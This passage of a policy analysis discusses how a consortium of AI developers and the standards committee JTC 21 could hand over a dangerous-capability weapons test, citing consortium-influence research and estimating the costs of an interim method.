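Membership of a consortium can bring influence even after the formal work has begun. In *Competing Through Cooperation* (2008), Aija Leiponen found that wireless companies with connections in outside consortia contributed more to the specifications of 3GPP, a partnership of formal standards bodies for mobile networks. A small developer would therefore need access to both SAFA and JTC 21, because it would gain less from a seat on JTC 21 if the leading laboratories had already settled their positions at SAFA.

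The five developers could reduce these problems by transferring the weapons test early. They could give JTC 21 the aim, the method and the supporting evidence as a proposal it could change, and let an independent organisation keep the questions. Companies could use the consortium's version voluntarily in the meantime, but that version would also need open participation, because customers might start asking for it immediately.

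Even this arrangement would give the interim version an advantage. If the formal work took 41 months, as it did for the quality management standard, and the five developers kept testing 20 models a year at €2 million each, they would spend about €137 million on the interim method before the new one was ready. They would have a strong reason to oppose any change that made their earlier results look unreliable. Setting an expiry date for the interim version before the first model was tested would make that opposition less effective.
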